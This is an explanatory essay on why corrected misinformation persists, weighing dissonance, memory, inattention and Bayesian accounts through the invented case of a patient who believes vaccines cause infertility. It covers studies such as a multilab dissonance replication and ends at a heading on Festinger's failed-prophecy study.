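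In the *retrieval* version, Dana's memory holds both the claim and the correction, and they compete. The claim is familiar and comes back easily, but remembering the correction takes effort. Zhou and Shen describe several ways this can fail: a person may forget which source said what, may never have linked the correction firmly to the claim, or may recall the claim automatically without the "false" label. Six months after the appointment, a friend tells Dana that she is having trouble getting pregnant. Dana thinks of the vaccine at once, but the correction doesn't come to mind, even though she could correctly report what her doctor had said if someone asked.

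Both versions can be true, since people might have both problems, but they imply different remedies. If Dana has a hole in her model, her doctor should fill it. If she cannot recall the correction, the doctor should make it more memorable or repeat it at the right time.

In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022) tried to make updating harder by having some people read a claim in one room and its correction in another. People tend to store what happens in different places as separate events, so the move should make the two messages harder to combine. In the first experiment, 112 students read the two halves of a report, on an emergency landing for example, either in one room or in two. Changing rooms made no difference. In a second experiment, which used virtual rooms, people who moved relied on the misinformation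 less, the opposite of what the model-updating version predicts. The researchers suggest that storing the two messages separately stopped the claim from interfering when people tried to recall the correction. However, the people who moved also had one fewer change of room between the correction and the final questions, which could have made the correction easier to recall.

Hey and colleagues found better evidence for updating. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. Each message came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source before reading each message, and others learned it afterwards but well before the final questions. If the problem lay in retrieval, knowing the source should have helped both groups. Source credibility mattered only when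 people knew the source beforehand, which suggests that it affects how people build their mental model of the event and has little effect on how they search their memory later.

The researchers also asked participants how they understood the story after the claim and again after the retraction. Credibility influenced the final judgments largely through how much of the original claim remained in the second set of answers. This is weaker evidence than the timing result because those answers and the final judgments both measure reliance on the original claim, so part of the link may come from people answering consistently. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that model updating alone could not explain.

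A correction usually has to repeat the claim it corrects, which can make the claim more familiar. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* warns that repetition makes a claim easier to process, and that people who cannot recall its source may then mistake familiarity for truth. This is one reason Zhou and Shen distrust frequent corrections. But in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a 2026 eye-tracking study of reading, an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its later influence. The reminder also improved memory for the retraction, so either version of the memory account could explain the benefit. Presumably the reminder helps readers notice that the claim and the retraction conflict.

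A detailed correction can still leave a gap in the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) had 365 people read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Corrections that explained the false report as a lie or an honest mistake worked no better than a plain correction. The researchers had expected any more striking correction to help, whichever version of the memory account was right. Perhaps it didn't because knowing why somebody reported paint and gas doesn't explain the explosions. For Dana, learning that the article's writer had made an error would be less useful than learning why those women could not conceive.

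The memory account can allow for some discomfort. Some psychologists suspect that people keep a corrected claim partly because the gap left by removing it is unpleasant, and they have run experiments to test this. But the account doesn't depend on discomfort. A person could leave the gap unfilled because filling it takes effort, or could fail to recall the correction, without feeling any discomfort.

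### Not thinking about accuracy

Most participants in these experiments read carefully because they expected questions, but people scrolling through social media often do not. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study reasoning and misinformation, argue that most people value accuracy and would rather not spread falsehoods, but often fail to think about accuracy when they read or share. They are thinking about other things, such as how shocking a post is or who will enjoy it.

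The inattention account differs from the claim that people care more about their group than about the truth. In the formula that Van Bavel and Pereira proposed, a person who accepts a convenient falsehood has weighed accuracy against belonging and chosen belonging. On the inattention account, the person might have put accuracy well ahead of belonging if they had considered it. Suppose that avoiding a false post is worth 6 to Dana and pleasing her friends is worth 3. When she thinks about accuracy, she will not forward a post that she can tell is false. If she thinks about it only one time in five, she will forward four out of five such posts. An observer who saw only the forwarded posts would wrongly conclude that she cares little for the truth.

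On this account, a reminder about accuracy should therefore improve what people share, even if it has nothing to do with the subject and contains no argument. The remedy is easy to apply because nobody has to change Dana's values, challenge her friends or explain anything about fertility. The case for the account depends heavily on how well such reminders work. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro recommend the same reminders, but Pennycook and Rand do not need to assume that the reminders work through discomfort.

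Inattention most plausibly explains how false claims spread and how people first come to believe them. Dana may have read the article late at night without asking who wrote it. Inattention is a much less plausible explanation for what happened in the doctor's office, where she and her doctor were discussing whether the claim was true. A reminder can only help people act on what they would conclude if they thought about the claim, and Dana has thought about it and still believes it.

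Dissonance and inattention may apply at different moments, because someone who forwards a post without considering whether it is true has not yet noticed any conflict to resolve.

### How blaming the source can be reasonable

A person could also remember the correction, think hard about accuracy and still keep a false belief, because the correction may deserve some doubt. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives the most developed version of this argument, which depends on *auxiliary hypotheses*, the background assumptions that link a belief to the evidence. Dana believes that the vaccine causes infertility. A study that finds no effect counts against that belief only if the researchers reported their results honestly. Strictly, the result conflicts with the combination of Dana's belief and the assumption of honesty, so Dana could give up either one. Philosophers call the difficulty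 of choosing between them the Duhem–Quine problem.

Astronomers have faced the same choice. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. He believed in Vulcan until he died, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier used much the same reasoning both times, protecting the theory by blaming something else, and it led him first to a discovery and then to a lasting error.

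Gershman answers the Duhem–Quine problem with probability theory. A reasoner should divide the blame between the belief and the auxiliary hypothesis according to how likely each was beforehand and how well each combination of the two predicts what happened. If the belief was likely beforehand and the auxiliary hypothesis was not, the reasoner should mostly blame the auxiliary hypothesis.

Suppose Dana starts out 70% sure that a vaccine causes infertility. She gives studies of this kind a 40% chance of being honest, whether or not the vaccine is harmful. She expects an honest study to report no effect 5% of the time if the vaccine is harmful and 95% of the time if it is harmless. She expects a dishonest study to report no effect 90% of the time in either case. The first step in working out what she should believe after a study reports no effect is to multiply the starting probability of each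 combination of harm and honesty by the chance that it would produce that result.

| Combination | Starting probability | Chance of a no-effect result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful vaccine, honest study | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Harmless vaccine, honest study | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 |
| Harmful vaccine, dishonest study | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.378 |
| Harmless vaccine, dishonest study | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 |
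| Total | 1.00 | | 0.668 |

The two rows with a harmful vaccine add up to 0.392. Dividing that by the total of all the rows gives Dana's new belief in the claim, about 0.59. The two rows with an honest study add up to 0.128, and dividing by the same total gives her new trust in studies, about 0.19. So the study lowers her belief a little and halves her trust in studies.

The result has so little effect on her belief because her suspicions led her to expect something like it anyway. She would have expected a no-effect result 56% of the time if the vaccine were harmful and 92% of the time if it were harmless, so the result is only about 1.6 times as likely if the vaccine is harmless. If her trust had started at 0.9, it would have been seven times as likely, and her belief would have fallen to 0.25 and her trust only to about 0.76.

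More of the same evidence would not help much. If Dana assumes a second study is exactly as honest or dishonest as the first, another no-effect result lowers her belief only from 0.59 to 0.57. Gershman concludes that attacking a central belief directly is relatively ineffective, and that a persuader should work on the assumptions that protect it. Dana's doctor might do better to find a study done without the vaccine's maker, or to explain how outsiders check the data.

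In Festinger's arithmetic, Dana gave the study less weight because doing so made her more comfortable. Here she trusts the study less because that follows from the probabilities, and she would do the same even if she badly wanted the vaccine to be safe. Someone who saw only that she trusted the study less after hearing its result could not tell which had happened.

Dissonance and ordinary inference predict some different results. Dana's refusal of the shot was the heaviest item in Festinger's ratio, but the table above omits it because it is not evidence about the vaccine. Ordinary inference therefore predicts that two women with the same beliefs and the same trust in studies will respond alike, even if only one has refused the shot. An investigator could also measure Dana's trust in studies before and after she hears the result. Ordinary inference could explain a fall from 0.4 to 0.19 on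 its own, but a fall to 0.05 would suggest that something else was also at work. The investigator would still have to ask why her trust started at 0.4, since Dana may have talked herself into distrusting studies when she refused the shot.

### Whether people reason this way

Gershman argues that stubbornness alone is not evidence of irrationality, though he does not claim that people are perfectly rational and allows that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings. His account requires people to consider only a few auxiliary hypotheses plausible, and those hypotheses must predict the evidence well. "The company faked the result" would lead Dana to expect exactly what she heard, whereas "the researchers were inexperienced" would not. Some evidence supports this view of how people think. When four-year-olds see a cause that works only some of the time, they tend to assume that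 something hidden is blocking it rather than blame chance.

In one of the more direct tests that Gershman describes, people looked for gold by choosing between two mines. Some knew that a bandit would sometimes replace a mine's contents with rocks. Others knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold. Nobody knew when this had happened. Rocks were therefore weaker evidence of a bad mine when there was a bandit, and people in that situation learned less from them. They discounted bad news because the bandit might have caused it, not to protect their self-respect. However, participants also favoured good news overall, by more than the set-up justified.

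A study by the economists Eil and Rao is harder to explain as inference. They told people how their intelligence and attractiveness ranked against others'. People took good news at face value and discounted bad news. Gershman points out that this could be reasonable, since someone with a high opinion of herself might suspect that a harsh judge was unfair. But participants who expected to rank near the bottom were also willing to pay not to learn their rank. Wanting to be right gives people no reason to pay to avoid free information, but expecting it to hurt does.

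Hey and colleagues found that participants took a blogger's unreliability into account only if they learned of it before reading the report. An ideal reasoner would trust the report less even if she found out five minutes afterwards. People may therefore weigh sources sensibly as they take in a message but fail to reconsider the message when they later learn more about its source, which would combine ordinary inference with a limit of memory.

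### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that findings from dissonance research are evidence against any theory that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. He proposes the case of a person who *accepts* evidence against a belief and then holds the belief more strongly, which he thinks no choice of starting assumptions could justify. He does not rely on ordinary stubbornness, because he concedes that a clever enough choice of assumptions can make most of it look rational.

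His main example is an experiment that the psychologist C. D. Batson published in 1975. Batson had people read an invented article about the discovery of ancient letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Participants then said whether they thought the article was true and answered questions about their faith. Christians who thought it was true believed more strongly afterward that Jesus was the Son of God, while those who dismissed it did not change their views.

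Ordinary inference can explain some increases in belief after contrary evidence. Suppose Dana thinks that dishonest companies publicize reassuring studies mainly when they have something to hide, so she puts the chance that a dishonest study of a harmless vaccine reports no effect at 0.1 instead of 0.9. With her trust at 0.4, hearing about the study would raise her belief from 0.70 to about 0.75. One of Mandelbaum's reviewers made a similar suggestion about religious belief. Mandelbaum replies that this explanation works only for people who reject the evidence, as Dana does here. If she were certain that the study was honest, her belief should fall to about 0.11, whatever she suspected about companies.

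He explains Batson's result with what he calls a *psychological immune system*. Contrary evidence causes discomfort, especially when it threatens a belief that is part of how people see themselves, and they strengthen the belief until the discomfort eases. The greater the threat, the stronger the response, which would explain why only people with strong opinions about the Kennedy assassination moved further apart after reading arguments on both sides. A team that had built a Bayesian model of such disagreements admitted that it could not explain this pattern.

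The argument depends on evidence that people accept a correction and then become surer of what it denies. Agreeing that an article is true may mean less than Mandelbaum supposes. In the invented letters, the writers reasoned that Jesus could not have been the Son of God because he had died. A Christian could believe that the letters were genuine but think that the writers had drawn the wrong conclusion. That would make it reasonable for her to keep her faith, but it would not easily explain why her faith grew. Mandelbaum also lists similar findings on gun control, nuclear power and other subjects, but there he describes people as *receiving* contrary information, which they could still reject.

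Some of Mandelbaum's other evidence is as hard to explain with dissonance as with Bayesian accounts. In studies by Anderson and colleagues, people formed a view about whether cautious or daring people make better firefighters, a question on which most had no prior opinion. They kept that view even after seeing strong evidence for the opposite. Mandelbaum treats this as a failure to learn from evidence and suggests that keeping a belief feels easier than changing it. But these people had little personal stake in firefighting. Like the students who read about the warehouse, they had an explanation in mind and kept using it.

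Even if Mandelbaum is right, his conclusion is limited, because he says that beliefs remote from a person's sense of self might still follow the rules of probability. Dana could reason in the ordinary way about most medicines and defend herself only on this one, where she has refused the shot and her friends are watching.

### Where the predictions differ

All these explanations fit the fact that Dana keeps her belief, so a useful test has to change something that matters under one explanation but not another. The clearest way to isolate discomfort is to give her something else to blame for it. Suppose the clinic tells her that its new lighting makes some visitors uneasy. If she feels tense while reading about the study, she may blame the lights and then have less reason to look for faults in the study. Under the other explanations, what the clinic says about the lighting should not matter.

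The remaining tests distinguish less clearly between the explanations. Giving Dana an alternative cause for the cases in the article would fill the gap in her mental model, but it would also weaken the evidence for her belief, so both the memory account and ordinary inference predict some benefit. Raising her trust in the study is most informative if an investigator varies the timing. Each entry in the table describes what should happen after a correction if nothing else about Dana's situation changes.

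| Explanation | Discomfort blamed on something else | Alternative cause supplied | Attention drawn to accuracy | Trust in the source raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | She finds less fault with the study | Helps only as far as the missing explanation made her uncomfortable | She notices the conflict more, and either drops the belief or looks harder for excuses | The study is harder to dismiss, so she drops the belief or finds another excuse |
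| Memory: model updating | No change | She uses the false claim much less | Little change | She uses the claim less, but only if her trust rises before she hears the correction |
| Memory: retrieval | No change | She uses the claim less if the alternative comes to mind first | She uses the claim less if the reminder makes her recall the correction | She uses the claim less, even if her trust rises after the correction |
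| Inattention | No change | Little change | She shares fewer claims that she can tell are false, but keeps beliefs she has already thought through | Little change unless she is thinking about accuracy |
| Ordinary inference | No change | Her belief falls somewhat, because the cases no longer support it | No change if she has already weighed the evidence | Her belief falls further, to 0.25 instead of 0.59 in the example, whenever her trust rises |

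## Whether discomfort keeps false beliefs in place

Dissonance is the only explanation so far in which Dana's belief depends on how she feels when her doctor corrects it. The psychologists Susmann and Wegener tested this idea in ten studies. They expected the retraction of a false claim to bother people more if the claim fit their attitudes, and they expected people to ease that discomfort by disregarding the retraction.

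In this research, an attitude is a general like or dislike. Someone who dislikes drug companies may welcome a story about a company hiding infertility cases and be sorry to see it retracted. Susmann and Wegener measured attitudes, discomfort and belief in seven of the studies, which had a total of 1,323 participants. The better a false claim fitted participants' attitudes, the more discomfort they felt when it was retracted. Those who felt more discomfort believed the claim more afterwards, and those who believed it more relied on it more when answering questions that required inference.

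Two earlier studies by the same researchers found that retractions made people uncomfortable and that this discomfort predicted continued belief in the retracted claim. The later studies also took people's attitudes into account, which could help explain why a correction that upsets Dana would hardly bother a stranger.

### Blaming the discomfort on something else

These correlations would look much the same if discomfort had no effect on belief. Dana might be uncomfortable because she has already decided that her doctor is wrong and resents having to listen. Or she might care so much about vaccines that corrections upset her and she is slow to change her mind. In both cases her discomfort would predict her continued belief without causing it.

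Anything an experimenter does to make a retraction more upsetting for some people than for others, such as insulting them, is likely to change other things too. A *misattribution* experiment avoids this problem by changing only what people think is causing their discomfort. Zanna and Cooper used this method in a 1974 dissonance study with 70 participants in seven groups, cited in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

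The clinic's remark about its lighting would be this kind of manipulation. If the clinic made the remark to a random half of its patients, both halves should have a similar mix of attitudes and feel about equally tense. Stubbornness then could not explain why patients who blamed the lights were less likely to keep the false belief.

Susmann and Wegener ran three studies of this kind with 574 participants in total, and concluded that discomfort causes continued belief. A third study in their earlier paper, which changed how participants interpreted their discomfort, led them to the same conclusion. These results are much better evidence for the dissonance account than the correlations are, because the memory and inattention accounts do not predict them. Susmann and Wegener suggest that retractions could work better if people interpreted their discomfort differently.

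Discomfort might affect belief in at least two ways. Dana might dismiss the study to feel better, as Festinger supposed. Or she might take her unease as a sign that the study is probably wrong, which is closer to ordinary inference from poor evidence than to dissonance reduction. The remark about the lighting would weaken both effects, so it can't distinguish them. An investigator could try to tell them apart by asking Dana how she feels after dismissing the study, since she should feel better if she dismissed it for relief.

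A more recent test had a less clear result. Douglas and Gibbon (2025), in *Discomfort explains the link between climate change attitudes and subsequent misinformation endorsement*, studied 787 people in the UK. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to climate change, then read a scenario that presented climate misinformation and later corrected it. A randomly chosen group of 251 also experienced a separate source of discomfort. If people in this group blamed some of their discomfort on that source, their attitudes should have had less influence on whether they still endorsed the misinformation.

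The result is compatible with the dissonance account but adds little support to it, despite the paper's confident title. In the control group, people who were more inclined to deny climate change endorsed the corrected misinformation more. This relationship was not reliable in the group with the second source of discomfort, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .301). If the second source had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. The control group also appears to have been about twice the size of the other, which would make the same relationship easier to detect there.

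### Forgetting the correction

People sometimes accept a correction and then return to the false belief weeks later, which psychologists call *belief regression*. Discomfort at the moment of correction does not easily explain this. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues followed 612 Americans for a month to find out how closely belief regression was tied to memory.

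Participants rated 16 false claims and 16 true ones from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). About two thirds of them then read a correction of each false claim and a confirmation of each true one, while the rest read neither. One of the false claims was that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. The correction repeated the claim, said it was false, explained that the body quickly gets rid of the kind of mercury found in vaccines, and cited an expert panel assembled by the World Health Organization. Participants rated the claims again straight away and a month later. Both times, those who had read the corrections also said whether they remembered the researchers presenting each claim as true or false.

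The researchers measured belief regression as the share of the original improvement that people lost:

belief regression = (belief after a month − belief just after the correction) / (belief before the correction − belief just after the correction)

If Dana's belief fell from 8 to 2 when she read a correction and had risen to 5 a month later, her score would be (5 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the correction had lost all its effect.

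People changed their minds readily at first, but much of the change faded. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation in how far people's beliefs regressed, after adjusting for measurement error. The researchers also distinguished *forgetting*, in which people believed a false claim and wrongly remembered the researchers presenting it as true, from *dissenting*, in which they remembered the correction but believed the claim anyway. Over the month, forgetting quadrupled and dissenting stayed about the same. Of those who believed the misinformation at the end, 57% thought the researchers had told them it was true.

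The link with memory is also a correlation, and part of it could arise because people who have forgotten what the researchers said guess from what they now believe. Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked half the participants about memory first and half about belief first, and the order made no difference. This makes it less likely that answering one question changed the answer to the other, but people could guess from their beliefs in either order.

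Forgetting could also be motivated, but ordinary forgetting is the simpler explanation for most of the drift back towards people's original beliefs. Tueanrat and Alamanos cite a list of ways to reduce dissonance that includes forgetting, and Dana would be more comfortable if she forgot what her doctor said. But belief in the true claims also drifted back towards its starting point after the researchers had confirmed them, and people have no obvious reason to want to forget that a fact is true. The drift was larger for the false claims, though most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared claims that people had believed to a similar degree at the start.

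The dissenters fit the dissonance account better, because they knew about the correction and did not accept it. They may be common in some settings. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which people read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly and then that they were not. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, and they relied on the original claim about as much as people who had never seen a correction. But few readers probably cared about the ages of passengers in an invented accident. The dissenters may have found the correction implausible, so dissent is not always a sign of discomfort.

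### Gaps in the story

In the model-updating version of the memory account, discomfort could be one reason people don't update their model. Hey and colleagues, whose experiment supported that version, cite Susmann and Wegener for this idea.

Their experiment varied the credibility of sources but did not test the role of discomfort. Participants' understanding of the story after the retraction explained only part of the effect of the retracting source's credibility, so something else must explain the rest. People's feelings about the retraction are one of many possible explanations.

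If gaps in a story are uncomfortable enough to make people keep believing false claims, any claim that explains something should be hard to retract. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, found that this often isn't so. In three experiments, they gave participants 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. In one experiment, they said that John had slept with his best friend's wife and that he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist, then later withdrew the claim about the affair. The affair would have explained why the couple saw a therapist, so the retraction left a gap in the story.

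The researchers expected participants to keep thinking worse of John after the retraction, but this happened in only one of the three experiments. In the other two, participants discounted the retracted claim completely. A gap in the story is therefore not enough to make a false claim last. Perhaps people can easily think of other reasons to see a therapist, or don't mind leaving the visit unexplained.

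Mickelberg and colleagues also describe a study by Thorson that is closer to Dana's situation. Participants read that a politician had taken donations from a convicted felon, and then that the allegation was false. The allegation continued to damage the politician's reputation only among people who supported the other party. Susmann and Wegener would predict this, since people would mind losing a claim that discredits an opponent. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest instead that people who already think the other party's politicians are untrustworthy may keep the claim because it fits with their other beliefs. Thorson's result could support either explanation, because the same people had both the motive and the prior belief.

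### How both explanations can be right

Discomfort and forgetting can both keep a false belief in place. Discomfort may lead people to reject a correction when they hear it, and people who accept the correction can later forget it and believe the false claim again.

In this invented example, 100 patients who share Dana's belief hear the same correction. Forty reject it at once because it makes them uncomfortable, and 60 accept it. Within a month, 30 of those 60 forget the correction and return to the false belief. The table shows how many patients would hold the false belief if the clinic could completely prevent either the rejection or the forgetting.

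| What the clinic does | Believers straight after the correction | Believers a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correction only | 40 | 70 |
| Also removes the discomfort | 0 | 50 |
| Also prevents the forgetting | 40 | 40 |
| Does all three | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who questioned these patients only as they left the clinic would conclude that discomfort was the whole problem and reminders were useless, while one who looked only at the change over the following month would conclude that memory was the whole problem. This may partly explain why researchers with different methods have reached different conclusions. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that the vast majority of misinformation studies measure belief immediately after a correction, although what people believe later matters more in ordinary life.

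Discomfort can also affect how well people remember a correction. If Dana is busy looking for faults in the study while her doctor explains it, she may not take in enough to remember the explanation. Or her discomfort could make the conversation more memorable, so that she remembers what her doctor said but still disagrees. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to measure people's discomfort when they are corrected and test their memory weeks later.

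### The one-dollar lie

Susmann and Wegener borrowed their explanation from dissonance theory, but most dissonance experiments concern people who act against their own opinions. Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known one in 1959. As Buttlar and colleagues describe it, participants did a boring task, and Festinger and Carlsmith then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task had been interesting.

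The stronger effect of the $1 payment surprised psychologists who thought that larger rewards had larger effects on people. Festinger argued that "I said it was interesting" conflicts with "it was boring", and that a large payment is a good reason for having lied. His ratio divides the weight of the boredom by the combined weight of the boredom and the payment. If the boredom has a weight of 4, a $1 payment a weight of 1 and a $20 payment a weight of 12, the dissonance is 4/5, or 0.8, for people paid $1, and 4/16, or 0.25, for people paid $20. People paid $1 cannot take back what they said, but they can reduce the dissonance by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

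Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In the *induced-compliance* method, participants write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start writing. Someone who had no choice can blame the experimenter, much as someone paid $20 can point to the money. People who felt free to refuse lack that excuse, so they should change their opinions more. By the 1960s, some psychologists regarded choice as necessary for this kind of attitude change, although Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency in general.

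### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this method in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had students argue for banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had only ten people in each group, and the groups differed by 2.4 standard deviations, whereas a typical effect in social psychology is about 0.4.

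For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Experts approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. In most laboratories, the students heard that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments in favour of the rise, and a second group wrote the same kind of arguments after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. The experimenters told all of them that a committee would read their arguments before making a decision.

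After exclusions, 3,822 students remained in the main comparison. Students rated their freedom and their support for the policy on nine-point scales, and their feelings while writing on five-point scales. Most had also rated the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much their support had changed. The table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Change in support for the policy | Uncomfortable | Conflicted |
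|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of choice | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not affect how much their opinions changed. The study was large enough to have a very good chance of detecting even a small effect of choice. Students who argued for the policy did move about half a point further than students who wrote about something else, but they remained firmly opposed, averaging about 2.6 out of 9.

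In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, says the effect of writing the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted. This counts against self-perception, an old rival explanation in which people infer their opinions from their own behaviour and need not feel any conflict.

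But the students may also have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees might find one or two of them convincing, even if the exercise isn't unpleasant. To check whether discomfort was responsible, Vaidis and colleagues tested whether the effect of the essay shrank once they accounted for students' feelings. The effect grew slightly. Among students who had argued for the policy after the reminder, those who felt worse supported it less.

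This result fits poorly with the theory but doesn't refute it. The students reported their feelings after giving their opinions, so some may already have eased their discomfort by changing their minds. Vaidis and colleagues add that they did not design the study to investigate feelings, and that dissonance researchers disagree about what the relationship should be.

In Susmann and Wegener's studies, the people who felt most uncomfortable held on hardest to the false claim. In the replication, the people who felt most uncomfortable held on hardest to their opposition to the policy. Both correlations could arise because people with strong views dislike having to consider the other side and are also hard to persuade. The misattribution experiments are therefore the main evidence for discomfort as a cause.

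### Whether the students felt they had a choice

Some dissonance researchers think the replication failed because the students who had no reminder still felt fairly free. Their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who favour the action-based version of the theory, argued in a 2024 commentary that these students would also have felt dissonance and changed their opinions, which would have hidden any effect of choice. Consent forms have also changed since 1983 and now tell students repeatedly that they can withdraw.

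Sleegers and colleagues replied by collecting earlier induced-compliance studies that reported how free people felt. Their own low-choice group felt freer than such groups usually do, but the low-choice groups in nine of the earlier studies felt freer still, and the original researchers interpreted all nine studies as support for the theory. The objection also works only if there is something like a threshold of felt freedom above which dissonance stops increasing. Students who received the reminder felt about two points freer than those who did not, so if dissonance rose steadily with freedom, their opinions should have changed at least a little more.

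In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, rather than by whether the student had received the reminder. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who felt free moved towards it. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), in which Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defend the theory, reports that a separate reanalysis by Lishner also linked feelings of choice to attitude change.

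The reanalyses lose the main advantage of an experiment, because nobody assigned these feelings at random. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students who strongly opposed higher fees might have both felt less free while writing and been less likely to change their minds. Students who generally feel in control of their lives might find it easier to revise their opinions, with or without dissonance. In the group that wrote about other topics, feeling free went with less change, and it is unclear how the theory would explain that. The result is also hard to reconcile with the objection about the low-choice group. Pauer and his co-authors assume that attitude change rises steadily with the sense of choice. If so, the reminder should have had some effect.

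Other objections concern the procedure. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic, as in an accidental misattribution experiment. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this should also have removed the effect of arguing for the policy, but the effect remained. Another suggestion was that a short, unrelated task at the start had made the conflict seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that dissonance would rarely occur in daily life if a few minutes of another task could remove it, because people are almost always doing something beforehand. They also worry that such after-the-fact explanations would make the theory impossible to refute.

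Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also ask why anyone would replicate the 1983 article, since only one of its two experiments found the predicted change in attitudes. That is a fair question, but the mixed result also weakens the original evidence. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 studies that used the essay method and varied how much choice participants had. Apart from their own, the typical study had about 14 people in each group and the largest had 70. A researcher would need 86 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance. Studies that small would miss many real effects, so the high proportion of successes in the literature suggests that unsuccessful studies went unpublished.

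Defenders of the theory also cite an experiment on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) report that the model's stated attitudes shifted after it wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin, and shifted further when it had ostensibly chosen which essay to write. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026) suggest that this may be the best proof that people behave the same way, because the model learned the pattern from people. Cummins and colleagues call the results "context window effects", meaning that earlier text in a conversation influences what the model writes next. Lehr and colleagues reply that they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they offer new data against the criticism. Even if they are right, the model could have picked up the pattern from descriptions of dissonance experiments,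 and its answers cannot show whether discomfort causes attitude change in people.

### From essays to beliefs about facts

The replication is only indirect evidence about Dana. The students had just argued against their own opinion about what their university should do, whereas someone else has contradicted Dana's belief about what a vaccine does. That conflict can arise without anyone giving her a choice, so the dissonance account of misinformation doesn't depend on the failed prediction about choice. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro do list a sense of free choice among the things that make false beliefs harder to keep, but their reason is that people resist pressure, which the replication did not test.

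The students also acted against their opinion, which the theory predicts should weaken it, whereas Dana acted on her belief when she refused the shot, which gives her a reason to keep it. If the results of the essay experiments carry over, they suggest that a single action changes people's views only slightly. But Festinger expected dissonance to grow with importance, and writing for a committee for five minutes is much less important than a decision about whether one can have children.

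The replication matters more as a warning about how much support the theory can give any particular claim, because psychologists once regarded the effect of choice as one of its best-established findings. Other parts of the theory may be sounder. Buttlar and colleagues mention a successful registered replication of research on people who care about animals but eat meat. But the claim that discomfort preserves misinformation needs evidence from studies of misinformation, above all the misattribution experiments. The three later ones averaged about 190 participants each, far more than most of the old essay studies. If each had only two groups, that would be just enough to detect an average-sized effect, and Douglas and Gibbon's larger study did not clearly find one. A large replication by independent laboratories, with plans registered in advance, would be a much stronger test.

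Researchers could also test the role of behaviour more directly by giving people a false claim about a product, having a random half publicly advise someone not to buy it, and then retracting the claim. If acting on a false belief makes it harder to give up, the people who gave the advice should keep believing the claim more often than those who only read it. If discomfort is the reason, the difference should shrink when participants can attribute their discomfort to something else, such as the lighting in the room.

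## What believers do when events prove them wrong

Dorothy Martin's followers saw their belief fail on a particular day, which can't happen to Dana because no single event could settle whether a vaccine causes infertility. Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group by posing as believers to see what its members would do when nothing happened. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), became the most famous evidence that people can believe something more strongly after events have disproved it.

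### The story in the book

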